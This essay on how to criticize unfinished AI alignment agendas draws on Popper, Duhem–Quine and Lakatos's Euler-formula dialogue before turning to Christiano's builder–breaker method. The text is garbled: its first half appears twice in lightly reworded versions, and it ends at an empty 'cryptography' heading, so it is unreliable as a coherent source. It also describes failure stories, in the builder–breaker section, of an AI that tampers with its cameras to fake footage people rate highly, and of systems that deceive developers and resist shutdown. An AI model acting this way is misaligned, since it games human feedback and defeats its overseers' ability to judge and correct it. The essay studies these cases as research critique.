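# How to criticize and falsify AI alignment research agendas that are not yet fully specified

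## What it means to test an unfinished plan for safe AI

AI alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. Researchers pursue it through research agendas, which are programmes of work with a stated goal and a hoped-for route to it that still has missing steps. One agenda might aim at a training method that keeps a system honest even when nobody can check its answers. Another might aim at a theory of what goals and decisions are, in the hope that it will later help someone build a safe system.

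An unfinished alignment plan is hard to test by trying it out, because most such plans concern systems that do not exist yet and would be so capable that people could no longer judge their work for themselves. Researchers can run proxy experiments today, using present systems or people to stand in for the future case. How much these experiments show depends on how strong the argument is that the stand-in resembles the real thing. Developers also cannot safely wait for the real system and fix mistakes as they turn up, because a very capable system with the wrong aims might hide those aims, resist shutdown, or do harm that nobody can reverse.

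Researchers disagree about how bad this problem is. At one extreme is the view that methods that work on each generation of models carry over to the next, so alignment is close to ordinary engineering. At the other is the view that success on weaker systems gives us almost no information about stronger ones. Anywhere in this range, much of the testing has to be done by argument rather than experiment, on plans that are still incomplete.

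### Four ways of being unfinished

Alignment agendas can be unfinished in different ways. Some depend on an undefined term, such as a plan to make a system report what it "knows" when nobody has defined what it means for a neural network to know something. Some need an algorithm that nobody has written, such as one that finds an explanation of a network's behaviour. Some rest on an unproved conjecture, for instance that a true answer is easier to defend before a human judge than a false one. And some don't explain how their results would make AI safer. For example, researchers may set out to understand how an agent reasons about a world that contains it, without explaining what a developer would do differently if they succeeded.

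A critic has to handle these gaps differently. A conjecture can be false, and a missing algorithm may turn out to be impossible or to need far too much computation. An undefined term cannot be false, but a critic may be able to show that every candidate definition includes something the plan needs to exclude. An unstated route from the research to a safer world is the hardest to criticize, because all the research could succeed and leave the world no safer.

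It helps to break an agenda into components, each of which is one claim, definition, algorithm or step that someone can examine on its own. A load-bearing claim is a component that, if false, would defeat the agenda or force a large change in it. An unfinished agenda also has gaps that people could fill in different ways, and each fully specified plan that could result is a completion. Refuting one completion doesn't rule out the others, but a critic can rule out every completion that depends on a load-bearing claim by showing that the claim is false.

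### What a failed test refutes

Karl Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science*, traced his views on testing to Vienna in 1919, where he had begun to distrust theories that explained everything, such as Alfred Adler's psychology. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another gives his life trying to save the child, Adler's theory attributes both acts to feelings of inferiority. The first man needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that the theory couldn't explain. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun in the sky should appear slightly displaced away from it. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and finding no displacement would have refuted the theory.

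Popper concluded that a theory is scientific to the extent that it rules something out, and that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction. He also described how people undermine a test by adding an assumption to rescue a refuted theory or, like soothsayers, by making predictions so vague that they can hardly fail.

Applied to an alignment agenda, Popper's demand is that its advocates say in advance what result would convince them that it does not work. Many agendas are at first too undeveloped for their advocates to give a good answer. Popper left room for such ideas, since he thought much of what Freud and Adler had seen was important and might one day play its part in a testable psychology. So an idea that is untestable now may still be right.

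Even a precise prediction can fail without showing that the theory behind it is false. A theory T yields a prediction O only when combined with auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ about instruments, starting conditions and the absence of outside disturbances. If O is false, at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ must be false, but we can't deduce which. Philosophers name this difficulty after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine.

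In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, eds., 1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos described an imaginary astronomer whose predictions keep failing but who never has to give up Newton's laws. The astronomer uses those laws to calculate the path of a newly found planet, and the planet strays from it. The astronomer suggests that an unseen second planet is pulling on the first, and waits three years for a telescope large enough to check. When the telescope shows nothing, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the second planet. A satellite is sent up and finds no cloud, so the astronomer suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments.

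Proxy experiments also let defenders of a plan blame a failure on something other than the plan. Suppose researchers try a new method of supervision on current language models, and human judges reach worse verdicts with it than without it. The method may be at fault, but the models may also have been too weak to show its benefits, the judges may have had too little practice, or the questions may have been poorly chosen. Good results support the method only if we also assume that a stronger system will behave like the weaker one, which is often what is in dispute.

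### Finding the faulty part: Euler's formula

If failure always falls on a bundle, a critic needs some way of tracing it to one member. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, worked through a famous case from geometry, written as a classroom dialogue with the real history in the footnotes. The class has noticed that for many solids with flat faces, or polyhedra, the number of vertices V, edges E and faces F obey Euler's formula:

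V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The Teacher offers a proof by the mathematician Cauchy that vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2 for every polyhedron.

We treat the surface as thin rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. The total of vertices minus edges plus faces should now be 1, and for the cube it is: 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. Next, we draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. The cube's flat network now has 8 vertices, 17 edges and 10 triangles. Finally, we remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and restoring the missing face makes it 2.

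The pupils doubt all three steps: flattening, triangulating and removing. The Teacher admits to being certain of none of them. The Teacher sees a proof as a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller conjectures, called lemmas, and so gives criticism more targets. One pupil removes a triangle from the middle of the network, like a piece from a jigsaw, and a face disappears with no edge or vertex. Lakatos called this a local counterexample because it refutes a lemma while the formula still holds for the cube. The Teacher replies that one should remove only triangles on the boundary. The pupil then finds an order of removal in which the eighth triangle, on the boundary by then, takes two edges and no vertex with it and splits the network in two. The Teacher retreats to the claim that *some* order of removal works, and another pupil complains that the proof no longer includes instructions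 for removing the triangles.

So far the formula itself is safe. Then a pupil brings in a cube with a cubic hollow inside it. It has the vertices, edges and faces of two cubes, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. This is a global counterexample, meaning one that refutes the conjecture itself.

One pupil wants to give up the conjecture entirely. Another, Delta, wants to exclude the case by definition. Delta says a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It deals with the hollow cube, but two tetrahedra joined along an edge form a single surface for which V − E + F = 3. Delta narrows the definition to exclude them, then narrows it again to exclude a picture frame. An exasperated classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which Lakatos notes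 in a footnote is more or less what Baltzer proposed in 1860. That definition makes the formula impossible to refute, but only because the formula no longer provides any information about solids.

A more modest response is to restrict the theorem. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) follows the dialogue to a version that covers only polyhedra with no cavities, no tunnels and no "multiple structures". The exceptions are at least explicit, but they are only the counterexamples already found, listed without examining the proof. The restricted theorem fails for the next solid, a small cube standing on top of a larger one, which has no cavity or tunnel but has a total of 3.

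Lakatos favoured going back to the proof to find which step fails for the hollow cube. Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, quotes his instructions to find the "guilty lemma", make it explicit, and build it into the conjecture as a condition. Here the guilty lemma is that the surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. The hollow cube's surface can't be, whether the face is taken from the inner or the outer cube. The formula is therefore claimed only for "simple" polyhedra, those that can be flattened after losing a face. This condition also excludes the joined tetrahedra and the picture frame. The small cube on the larger one fails at the triangulating step instead, because the face around its base is a ring, and a line drawn across a ring does not cut it in two. Excluding it requires a second condition, that no face has a hole in it.

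| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | none |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | flattening |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | flattening |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | flattening |
| Small cube on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | triangulating |

A repair, as the term is used below, is a change to an agenda that answers a counterexample and exposes the agenda to new tests. A retreat answers the counterexample by claiming less or by becoming vaguer. Delta's definitions are retreats. Making the guilty lemma a condition of the theorem is a repair, even though the new theorem covers fewer solids than Euler's guess did, because anyone can test it by taking a solid nobody has yet considered, checking whether it flattens, and counting its vertices, edges and faces. The repair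 also led to a formula for surfaces with tunnels. For a surface with g tunnels and no ring-shaped faces, the total is 2 − 2g, so the picture frame, with one tunnel, should give 0.

The method's conditions can exclude cases where the conjecture holds. Bağçe and Başkent give the example of a picture frame whose front and back are each a single ring, which satisfies Euler's formula but fails the proof's conditions. A proof can also depend on hidden lemmas, which are assumptions it uses without stating. The philosopher Gregory Currie writes the original conjecture, that every polyhedron satisfies the formula, as ∀x(Px → Qx), and the improved theorem as ∀x(P′x → Qx), where P′ combines the premises of the proof. He reasons that if a counterexample meets every premise on the list, the list must lack one. A cylinder, if one counts it as a polyhedron, has 3 faces, 2 edges and no vertices, so its vertices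 minus edges plus faces equal 1, not the 2 that the formula requires. Removing its curved side separates the top from the bottom, so the proof had relied on the unstated assumption that the surface stays in one piece when a face is removed. Bağçe and Başkent object that nobody can know when the last such assumption has been found. This is a more serious problem in alignment than in geometry, because the case that reveals the last hidden assumption might be an accident.

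Another difference is that an alignment researcher who has a theorem still has to explain how it makes a system safe, while a geometer can stop at the theorem. Three of the four gaps also appear in the classroom (the Teacher never defined "polyhedron" either), but the unstated route to safety does not.

### Judging a programme over time

The 1970 essay in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume extends this way of thinking from single conjectures to whole research programmes. A programme has a hard core of a few claims that its members have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a test fails. In Newtonian physics, the laws of motion and gravitation were the hard core, and assumptions about unseen planets and telescope optics belonged to the belt. In an alignment agenda, the core might be the claim that people can supervise an AI system more capable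 than themselves if other AI systems help them, and the belt might include particular training schemes.

Defenders of a research programme can always adjust its protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, so Lakatos proposed judging the series of adjustments as a whole. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that nobody would otherwise have expected and at least occasionally such a prediction comes true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

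Lakatos was also patient with early versions of a theory. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed point-like sun, which his own third law forbids. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, and gave the bodies size. He must have known that the first models were false, so a critic who refuted one would have told him nothing new. Lakatos was deliberately departing from Popper here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) reports his complaint that simple versions of falsificationism make too many good scientists look irrational for keeping ideas that, by falsificationist standards, they should have considered refuted.

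Lakatos held that a theory is not falsified until a better one is available. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to keep *studying* a safety agenda, but it is dangerous to use it when deciding whether to *rely* on one. An astronomer loses little by keeping a poor theory of the planets until a better one turns up. A developer whose only safety plan has a known flaw can reject it without having a better one, by declining to build the system.

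A critic doesn't have to wait until a plan is complete. As Lakatos wrote in a footnote, "Criticism does not assume a fully articulated deductive structure: it creates it." Through the hollow cube, the class discovered what the proof had been assuming, and a good objection to a vague agenda can likewise reveal the agenda's assumptions.

### Two opposite errors

A critic can reject a plan that its authors could have completed. This happens when the critic treats a gap as a refutation, or attacks a simplified version that the authors already mean to replace. In a young field, I suspect the most common error is to show that one way of completing the plan fails and conclude that they all do.

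## What it means to test an unfinished plan for safe AI

Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. Researchers pursue it through research agendas, which are programmes of work with a stated goal and a hoped-for route to it, some steps of which are still missing. One agenda might aim at a training method that keeps a system honest even when nobody can check its answers. Another might aim at a theory of what goals and decisions are, in the hope that it will later help someone build a safe system.

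An unfinished alignment plan is hard to test by trying it out, because most such plans concern future systems that would be more capable than any now running and whose work people could no longer judge for themselves. Researchers can run proxy experiments today, which use present systems or people to stand in for the future case. The weaker the argument that the stand-in resembles the future case, the less these experiments show. Developers also cannot safely wait until the future systems exist and fix mistakes as they turn up, because a very capable system with the wrong aims might hide those aims, resist shutdown, or do irreversible harm.

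Researchers disagree about how much results on current AI models reveal about stronger ones. At one extreme is the view that methods that work on each generation of models carry over to the next, so alignment is close to ordinary engineering. At the other is the view that success on weaker systems is almost no evidence about stronger ones. Whichever view is right, much of the testing has to be done by reasoning about incomplete plans.

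### Four ways of being unfinished

Alignment agendas can be unfinished in different ways. Some depend on an undefined term. For example, a plan may be to make a system report what it "knows", when nobody has defined what it means for a neural network to know something. Others lack an algorithm they need, such as a procedure for finding an explanation of a network's behaviour. Some rest on an unproved conjecture, for instance that a true answer is easier to defend before a human judge than a false one. Others don't explain how their results would make AI safer. For example, researchers may try to understand how an agent reasons about a world that contains it, without explaining what a developer would do differently with that understanding.

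A critic has to handle each kind of gap in a plan differently. A conjecture can be false, and a missing algorithm may turn out to be impossible or to need far too much computation. An undefined term cannot be false, but a critic may be able to show that every candidate definition includes something the plan needs to exclude. An unstated route from the research to safe AI is the hardest to criticize, because all the research could succeed and leave the world no safer.

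It helps to break an agenda into components, each a single claim, definition, algorithm or step that someone can examine on its own. A load-bearing claim is a component whose falsity would defeat the agenda or force a large change in it. A completion is a fully specified plan that people could produce by filling the agenda's gaps, and an unfinished agenda can have many of them. Refuting a load-bearing claim rules out every completion that depends on it, so critics don't have to refute those completions one at a time.

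### What a failed test refutes

In the lecture *Science*, Karl Popper (1957) traced his views on testing to Vienna in 1919, where he had begun to distrust theories that explained everything. One was Alfred Adler's psychology, which Popper illustrated with a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men suffer from feelings of inferiority; the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that would contradict the theory. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun in the sky should appear shifted slightly away from it. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and finding no shift would have refuted the theory.

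Popper concluded that a theory is scientific to the extent that it rules something out, and that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction. He also described how people spoil a test, either by adding an assumption to rescue a theory after it has been refuted or by making the prediction so vague, as soothsayers do, that it can hardly fail.

Applying Popper's demand to an alignment agenda means asking its advocates what result would convince them that it does not work, and whether they will name that result before it comes in. Advocates of many agendas have no good answer at first, simply because the work is new. Popper thought that much of what Freud and Adler had written was important and might one day play a part in a testable psychology, even though he considered their theories untestable. So an idea that cannot be tested yet may still be right.

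Even when a sharp prediction fails, the theory behind it may still be true, because nobody tests a theory T alone. The prediction O follows from T together with auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ about instruments, starting conditions and the absence of outside disturbances. If O turns out false, at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine.

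In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagined an astronomer who never has to give up Newton's laws, even though prediction after prediction fails. The astronomer uses the laws to calculate the path of a newly found planet, and the planet strays from it. The astronomer proposes that an unseen second planet is pulling on the first, and waits three years for a telescope large enough to look. When the telescope shows nothing, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the second planet. A satellite is sent up and finds no cloud, so the astronomer suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments.

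A failed proxy experiment can also be blamed on something other than the plan being tested. Suppose researchers try a new method of supervision on current language models, and human judges reach worse verdicts with it than without it. The method may be at fault, but it's also possible that the models were too weak to show its benefits, the judges had too little practice, or the questions were poorly chosen. Good results support the method only if we assume that a stronger system will behave like the weaker one, and that assumption is often what is in dispute.

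### Finding the faulty part: Euler's formula

If failure always falls on a bundle, a critic needs some way of tracing it to one member. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, worked through a famous case from geometry as a classroom dialogue, with the real history in the footnotes. The class has noticed that for many solids with flat faces, or polyhedra, the numbers of vertices V, edges E and faces F obey Euler's formula:

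V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The Teacher offers a proof by the French mathematician Cauchy that vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2 for every polyhedron.

If we imagine the surface as thin rubber, we can cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The total, vertices minus edges plus faces, should now be 1, and for the cube it is: 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. Next, we draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube's flat network now has 8 vertices, 17 edges and 10 triangles. Finally, we remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total still does not change. The last triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and restoring the missing face brings the total to 2.

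The pupils doubt all three steps (flattening, triangulating and removing), and the Teacher is not sure of them either. The Teacher sees a proof as a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller conjectures, or lemmas, and so gives critics more to test. One pupil points out that removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes a face but no edge or vertex. Lakatos called this a local counterexample, since it refutes a lemma while the formula still holds for the cube. The Teacher replies that one should remove only triangles on the boundary. The pupil then finds an order of removal in which the eighth triangle, on the boundary by then, takes two edges and no vertex with it and splits the network in two. The Teacher retreats to the claim that *some* order of removal works, and another pupil complains that the proof no longer says how to find that order.

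The formula itself stands until a pupil brings in a cube with a cubic hollow inside it. This solid has the vertices, edges and faces of two cubes, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. It is a global counterexample, one that refutes the conjecture itself.

One pupil wants to scrap the conjecture. Another, Delta, wants to exclude the hollow cube by defining a polyhedron as a surface rather than a solid, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra, one inside the other. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It works until someone joins two tetrahedra along an edge, which makes a single surface with V − E + F = 3 instead of 2. Delta narrows the definition to exclude this surface, then narrows it again to exclude a picture frame. An exasperated classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, and Lakatos notes in a footnote that the mathematician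 Baltzer had proposed roughly this in 1860. No polyhedron could then refute the formula, and nobody could learn anything about solids from it.

A more modest response is to restrict the theorem. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, follow the dialogue to a version that covers only polyhedra with no cavities, no tunnels and no "multiple structures". This version at least states its exceptions openly, but it only lists counterexamples already found and takes no account of the proof. Another counterexample soon follows, a small cube standing on top of a larger one, which has no cavity or tunnel but has a total of 3.

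Lakatos favoured going back to the proof to find the step that the hollow cube breaks. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (Corfield, 2009) quotes his instructions to spot the "guilty lemma", make it explicit, and build it into the conjecture as a condition. Here the guilty lemma is that the surface will stretch flat once a face is removed. The hollow cube's surface won't, whether the face comes from the inner or the outer cube. We can therefore call a polyhedron simple if it does stretch flat after losing a face, and claim the formula only for simple polyhedra. This condition also excludes the joined tetrahedra and the picture frame. The small cube on the larger one breaks the triangulating step instead, because the face around its foot is a ring, and a line across a ring does not cut it in two. Excluding this shape requires a second condition, that no face has a hole.

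| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | none |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | flattening |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | flattening |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | flattening |
| Small cube on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | triangulating |

The same contrast applies to research agendas. A repair answers a counterexample and exposes the agenda to new tests, while a retreat answers it by claiming less or by becoming vaguer. Delta's definitions are retreats. Building in the guilty lemma also claims less, since the new theorem covers fewer solids than Euler's guess did, but it is a repair because anyone can take a solid nobody has yet considered, check whether it flattens, and then count. The repair also led to a more general result. For a surface with g tunnels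 and no ring-shaped faces, the total is 2 − 2g, so the picture frame, with one tunnel, should give 0.

The method has limits. Corfield doubts that it captures how mathematicians in general reshape their concepts. The conditions it adds to a theorem can also exclude shapes that satisfy Euler's formula. Bağçe and Başkent give the example of a picture frame whose front and back are each a single ring. Other conditions may be missing because the proof relies on hidden lemmas. The philosopher Gregory Currie writes the original conjecture as ∀x(Px → Qx), meaning that every polyhedron satisfies the formula, and the improved theorem as ∀x(P′x → Qx), where P′ gathers up the premises of the proof. He reasons that if a counterexample meets every listed premise, the list must lack one. A cylinder, if one allows it as a polyhedron, has no vertices, 2 edges and 3 faces, which gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 instead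 of the 2 that the formula requires. Removing its curved side separates the top from the bottom, so Cauchy had been relying on the unstated assumption that the surface stays in one piece. Bağçe and Başkent ask how anyone could know that the last such assumption has been found. This problem is more serious in alignment than in geometry, because the last hidden assumption might be revealed only by an accident.

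Another difference is that a geometer can stop once the theorem is proved, whereas an alignment researcher with a theorem still has to explain how it makes a system safe. The classroom example includes an undefined term ("polyhedron"), a missing algorithm and unproved conjectures, but it has no equivalent of the missing explanation of how an agenda's results would lead to safety.

### Judging a programme over time

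In his 1970 essay in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, Lakatos extended this way of thinking from single conjectures to whole research programmes. A programme has a hard core of a few claims that its members have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a test fails. In Newton's programme, the laws of motion and gravitation were the hard core, and assumptions about unseen planets and telescope optics belonged to the belt. In an alignment agenda, the core might be the claim that people can supervise a system stronger than themselves with help from other AI systems, and the belt might include particular training schemes.

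Since defenders can always adjust the belt, Lakatos proposed judging the series of adjustments. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that nobody would otherwise have expected, and if at least occasionally such a prediction comes true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain failures away, in which case its members may have to abandon even the core.

Lakatos was patient with early versions of a theory. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed point-like sun, which his own third law forbids. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, and gave the bodies size. He must have known that the first models were false, so a critic who refuted one would have taught him nothing. In being patient, Lakatos deliberately departed from Popper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought that naive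 versions of falsificationism made too many scientists look irrational for keeping ideas that, by that standard, they should have counted as refuted.

Lakatos held that nobody has falsified a theory until a better one is available. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to keep studying a safety agenda, but dangerous for deciding whether to rely on it. An astronomer loses little by keeping a poor theory of the planets until a better one turns up. A developer whose only safety plan has a known flaw can decline to build the system instead of relying on the plan.

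A critic doesn't have to wait until a plan is complete. Lakatos wrote in a footnote, "Criticism does not assume a fully articulated deductive structure: it creates it." The students in his dialogue discovered what they had been assuming when they considered the hollow cube as a counterexample, and a good objection to a vague agenda can help its proponents discover their own assumptions.

### Two opposite errors

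A critic can reject a plan that its authors could have completed. This can happen when the critic treats a gap as a refutation, attacks a simplified version that the authors already mean to replace, or shows that one completion fails and concludes that they all do. The field then loses a method that might have worked, and it does not have many such methods.

The opposite error is failing to reject a plan that nothing could count against. Its advocates never specify which ways of filling in the details they have in mind, so whenever a critic refutes one version, they say they meant another. Such a plan can take up years of work, and a developer may come to trust it because nobody has refuted it.

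To avoid the first error, a critic has to say which component fails and whether any completed version of the plan could work without it. To avoid the second, advocates have to name a claim the plan depends on and say what would make them give it up. Some alignment researchers play both roles in what they call the builder–breaker method, in which they propose a plan and then look for a case where its assumptions hold but it still fails.

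## The builder–breaker method: alternating proposals and counterexamples

Paul Christiano described this method in a 2021 essay, *My research methodology*. In December 2021, he was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). The names "Builder" and "Breaker" come from a later ARC report on eliciting latent knowledge, which presents its research as a dialogue between the two.

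Christiano wanted to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which AI systems strategically deceive their developers and resist correction. Whether a training method produces such a system may depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what future neural networks will learn. He therefore adopted a worst-case standard, under which a plan must be safe however those facts turn out. A plan fails this standard if it has a failure story, an informal counterexample that describes a plausible, even if unlikely, sequence of events in which the plan goes wrong. The training method must also be competitive, meaning that it costs little more and performs little worse than the unsafe alternative. Otherwise, a plan could pass by producing a system too weak to be useful.

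A worst-case standard would be unreasonable in many kinds of engineering. Christiano saw no reason to think, for example, that anyone could design a bridge that stays up in the worst case. He compared egregious misalignment instead to unzipping a malicious file that makes the computer send every keystroke to a stranger. Careless code allows this, but good code should prevent it whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. Some commenters replied that egregious misalignment is the default result of optimizing hard for almost anything, and that nobody could yet sketch a design that avoids it. Christiano agreed that it was in some sense the default without extensive countermeasures, but he thought it so different from what developers want that they might be able to exclude it completely. Searching for a plan that survives counterexamples is one way to test that conjecture.

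*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often conflate several distinct reasons for assuming the worst. Some of Christiano's reasons were practical and did not require believing that the worst would happen. It is often quicker to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice, and researchers can use toy cases, since the algorithm is supposed to work in those too. A plan that survives many different failure stories also has a better chance of working on kinds of AI that nobody foresaw.

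### The procedure

Christiano alternates between thinking of an algorithm that might be safe and telling a story about how it fails. One plausible story is enough to rule the algorithm out, and he then looks for another that would not fail that way.

Christiano treats a story as plausible until someone shows it isn't, and he tests it by adding detail. Suppose the story is that training produces a network that behaves well at first and later turns on its developers. He asks what kind of network this is and why it would turn on them. He may find that a different network would do better in training or be easier for training to find. The story is then inconsistent, so he tries to tell it another way.

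If a researcher can't think of a failure story, the algorithm may be too vague to attack, and the next step is to specify it more precisely. If they still can't find one, they can ask why failure stories seem impossible and try to write an argument that none can exist.

When every known algorithm has failed, Christiano may add an assumption about the world and discard the failure stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with aligned AI can gain influence by any strategy that an unaligned AI could use. Adding an assumption narrows the agenda's claims, so it can easily be a retreat. It is a repair only if the researchers state the assumption openly and someone can test it, as with the guilty lemma in the proof of Euler's formula. One commenter thought alignment researchers were too reluctant to add assumptions, and suggested using simulations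 and experiments to support the claim that a particular failure is very unlikely.

The best outcome is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story. Developers should then implement it and see how it works in practice. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. That estimate covers strategies that look safe to the people attacking them, and some of those may still be unsafe. He also saw value in a failed search that identifies "hard cases" for alignment, which are simple situations where egregious misalignment seems inevitable.

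Computer scientists use a similar loop to write programs that meet a specification, as one commenter pointed out. The goal is an alignment proposal x that is safe in every plausible world y:

∃x ∀y P(x, y)

Here P(x, y) means that x is safe in y. The loop has three steps:

1. Choose a proposal x, and start an empty list of worlds Y.
2. Look for a world y in which x is not safe. If there is none, x is the solution.
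3. Add y to Y, find a new x that is safe in every world on the list, and go back to step 2.

Alternating between proposals and counterexamples divides a hard problem into easier ones. Step 2 covers many worlds but only one proposal, and step 3 covers many proposals but only the few worlds on the list. A computer can sometimes prove in step 2 that no counterexample exists, but an alignment researcher who finds none may have missed one.

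### A plan that fakes the video

Christiano's first example is an AI that observes the world through cameras and acts through motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will record after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the developers train a second model to predict these ratings. To decide what to do, the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

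In the failure story, the first model becomes better at predicting the world than the people who rate its videos. Some plans would gain influence in ways that the model predicts accurately but that no person could recognize. The AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show convincing fake footage. Because this footage can look better than any future the AI could actually produce, the search selects a plan that fakes the video. Both models can be accurate throughout, with the first correctly predicting the fake footage and the second correctly predicting that people will like it.

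People cannot picture a plan they could not understand, so one commenter retold the story with dim goblins replacing the humans and an AI about as clever as a person. The goblins want help assembling furniture, and they rate videos by how much finished furniture they see. The AI turns off its cameras, drags in furniture from the office next door, and turns the cameras back on. The goblins conclude that it can create furniture by magic. The trick keeps working because they keep replacing the furniture that disappears next door.

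The story counts against every version of the proposal in which unaided people judge plans by predictions that a plan could fake without their noticing. A natural fix is to give these people AI assistants that point out what they have missed. One objection to iterated amplification, Christiano's own fix of this kind, is that the predictive model may contain information the assistants cannot access.

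### Imitative generalization: a story that fails as told

Imitative generalization is a proposal for getting at that information. Ordinary training searches for network weights that predict the data well, and people may have no idea what the weights mean. Imitative generalization searches instead for a set of notes, z, that people can understand and that helps them predict the data. If the data are pairs of questions xᵢ and answers yᵢ, the search looks for the notes that maximize

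log P(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where both probabilities are human judgements. P(z) is how likely people think it is that the notes are true, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they would give to the right answer after reading the notes. The developers then train a network to imitate the answers that people with the best notes would give to new questions. For example, people who don't know a language can't judge translations from it. The search might find them a grammar and a dictionary, and the network would learn to translate as they would with those books in hand.

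In the failure story, the best notes might describe a room as a mass of moving particles and add a short rule for turning the particles' positions into a camera image. People who worked through these notes could predict the video but could not tell whether anyone in the room was safe. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah wrote in a summary of Christiano's essay that the search may learn low-level facts that help with prediction without learning how they connect to things people care about.

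One commenter could not see how this leads to egregious misalignment. People would notice that the notes didn't answer their questions and send the AI back to search again before letting it choose any plans. If people check the notes, the story cannot happen as told, because it requires them to rely on notes they know to be inadequate.

A weaker version still applies, because notes that describe the room in human terms may predict less well or take far more computation to find. Developers who insisted on such notes would then have a worse system than rivals who accepted any network that predicted well. Ben Pace's review of the essay summarized the argument against imitative generalization as a claim that the method is uncompetitive. Being uncompetitive is a smaller failure than producing a deceptive AI, but Christiano's standard rules out both kinds of failure.

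### What counts as plausible

Shah liked the method but did not feel able to use it, because it relies on intuition about which failure stories to accept. He offered one that seems to apply to any plan. Developers train a model but fail to consider some circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in the one they missed, and that circumstance then arises. If this is always a valid objection, no plan can pass, and the method has the fault Popper found in Adler's psychology, because its result is the same whatever the facts.

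Christiano replied that he starts with a story like this and then asks what the rule of thumb is and why its failure would be deadly. He can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, so after adding a limited amount of detail he has to decide whether the story is plausible enough, which he agreed takes discretion. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* similarly criticizes Christiano's essay for describing the research loop at a high level without giving details about its steps.

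Another commenter asked how strictly to read the word "plausible". Counting everything logically and physically possible would rule out almost every plan, while counting only likely events would abandon the worst-case standard. Christiano saw plausibility as a spectrum and didn't think he needed to draw a firm line. He thought researchers could keep going as the most plausible remaining failure became less and less plausible, until it was obviously implausible. That seems reasonable while the objections are as strong as the faked video, but it will help less near the end, when two researchers may disagree about whether a far-fetched story rules a plan out.

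Theorists who design algorithms also start from vague hard cases. They may ask what happens if a graph consists of two dense clusters with only two edges between them. Christiano acknowledged that these theorists are in a stronger position, because they can list every point and edge of the graph if challenged, and nobody can do that for a story about the world. He thought the difference was usually one of degree, since theorists rarely need to write out the whole graph.

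### The comparison with cryptography

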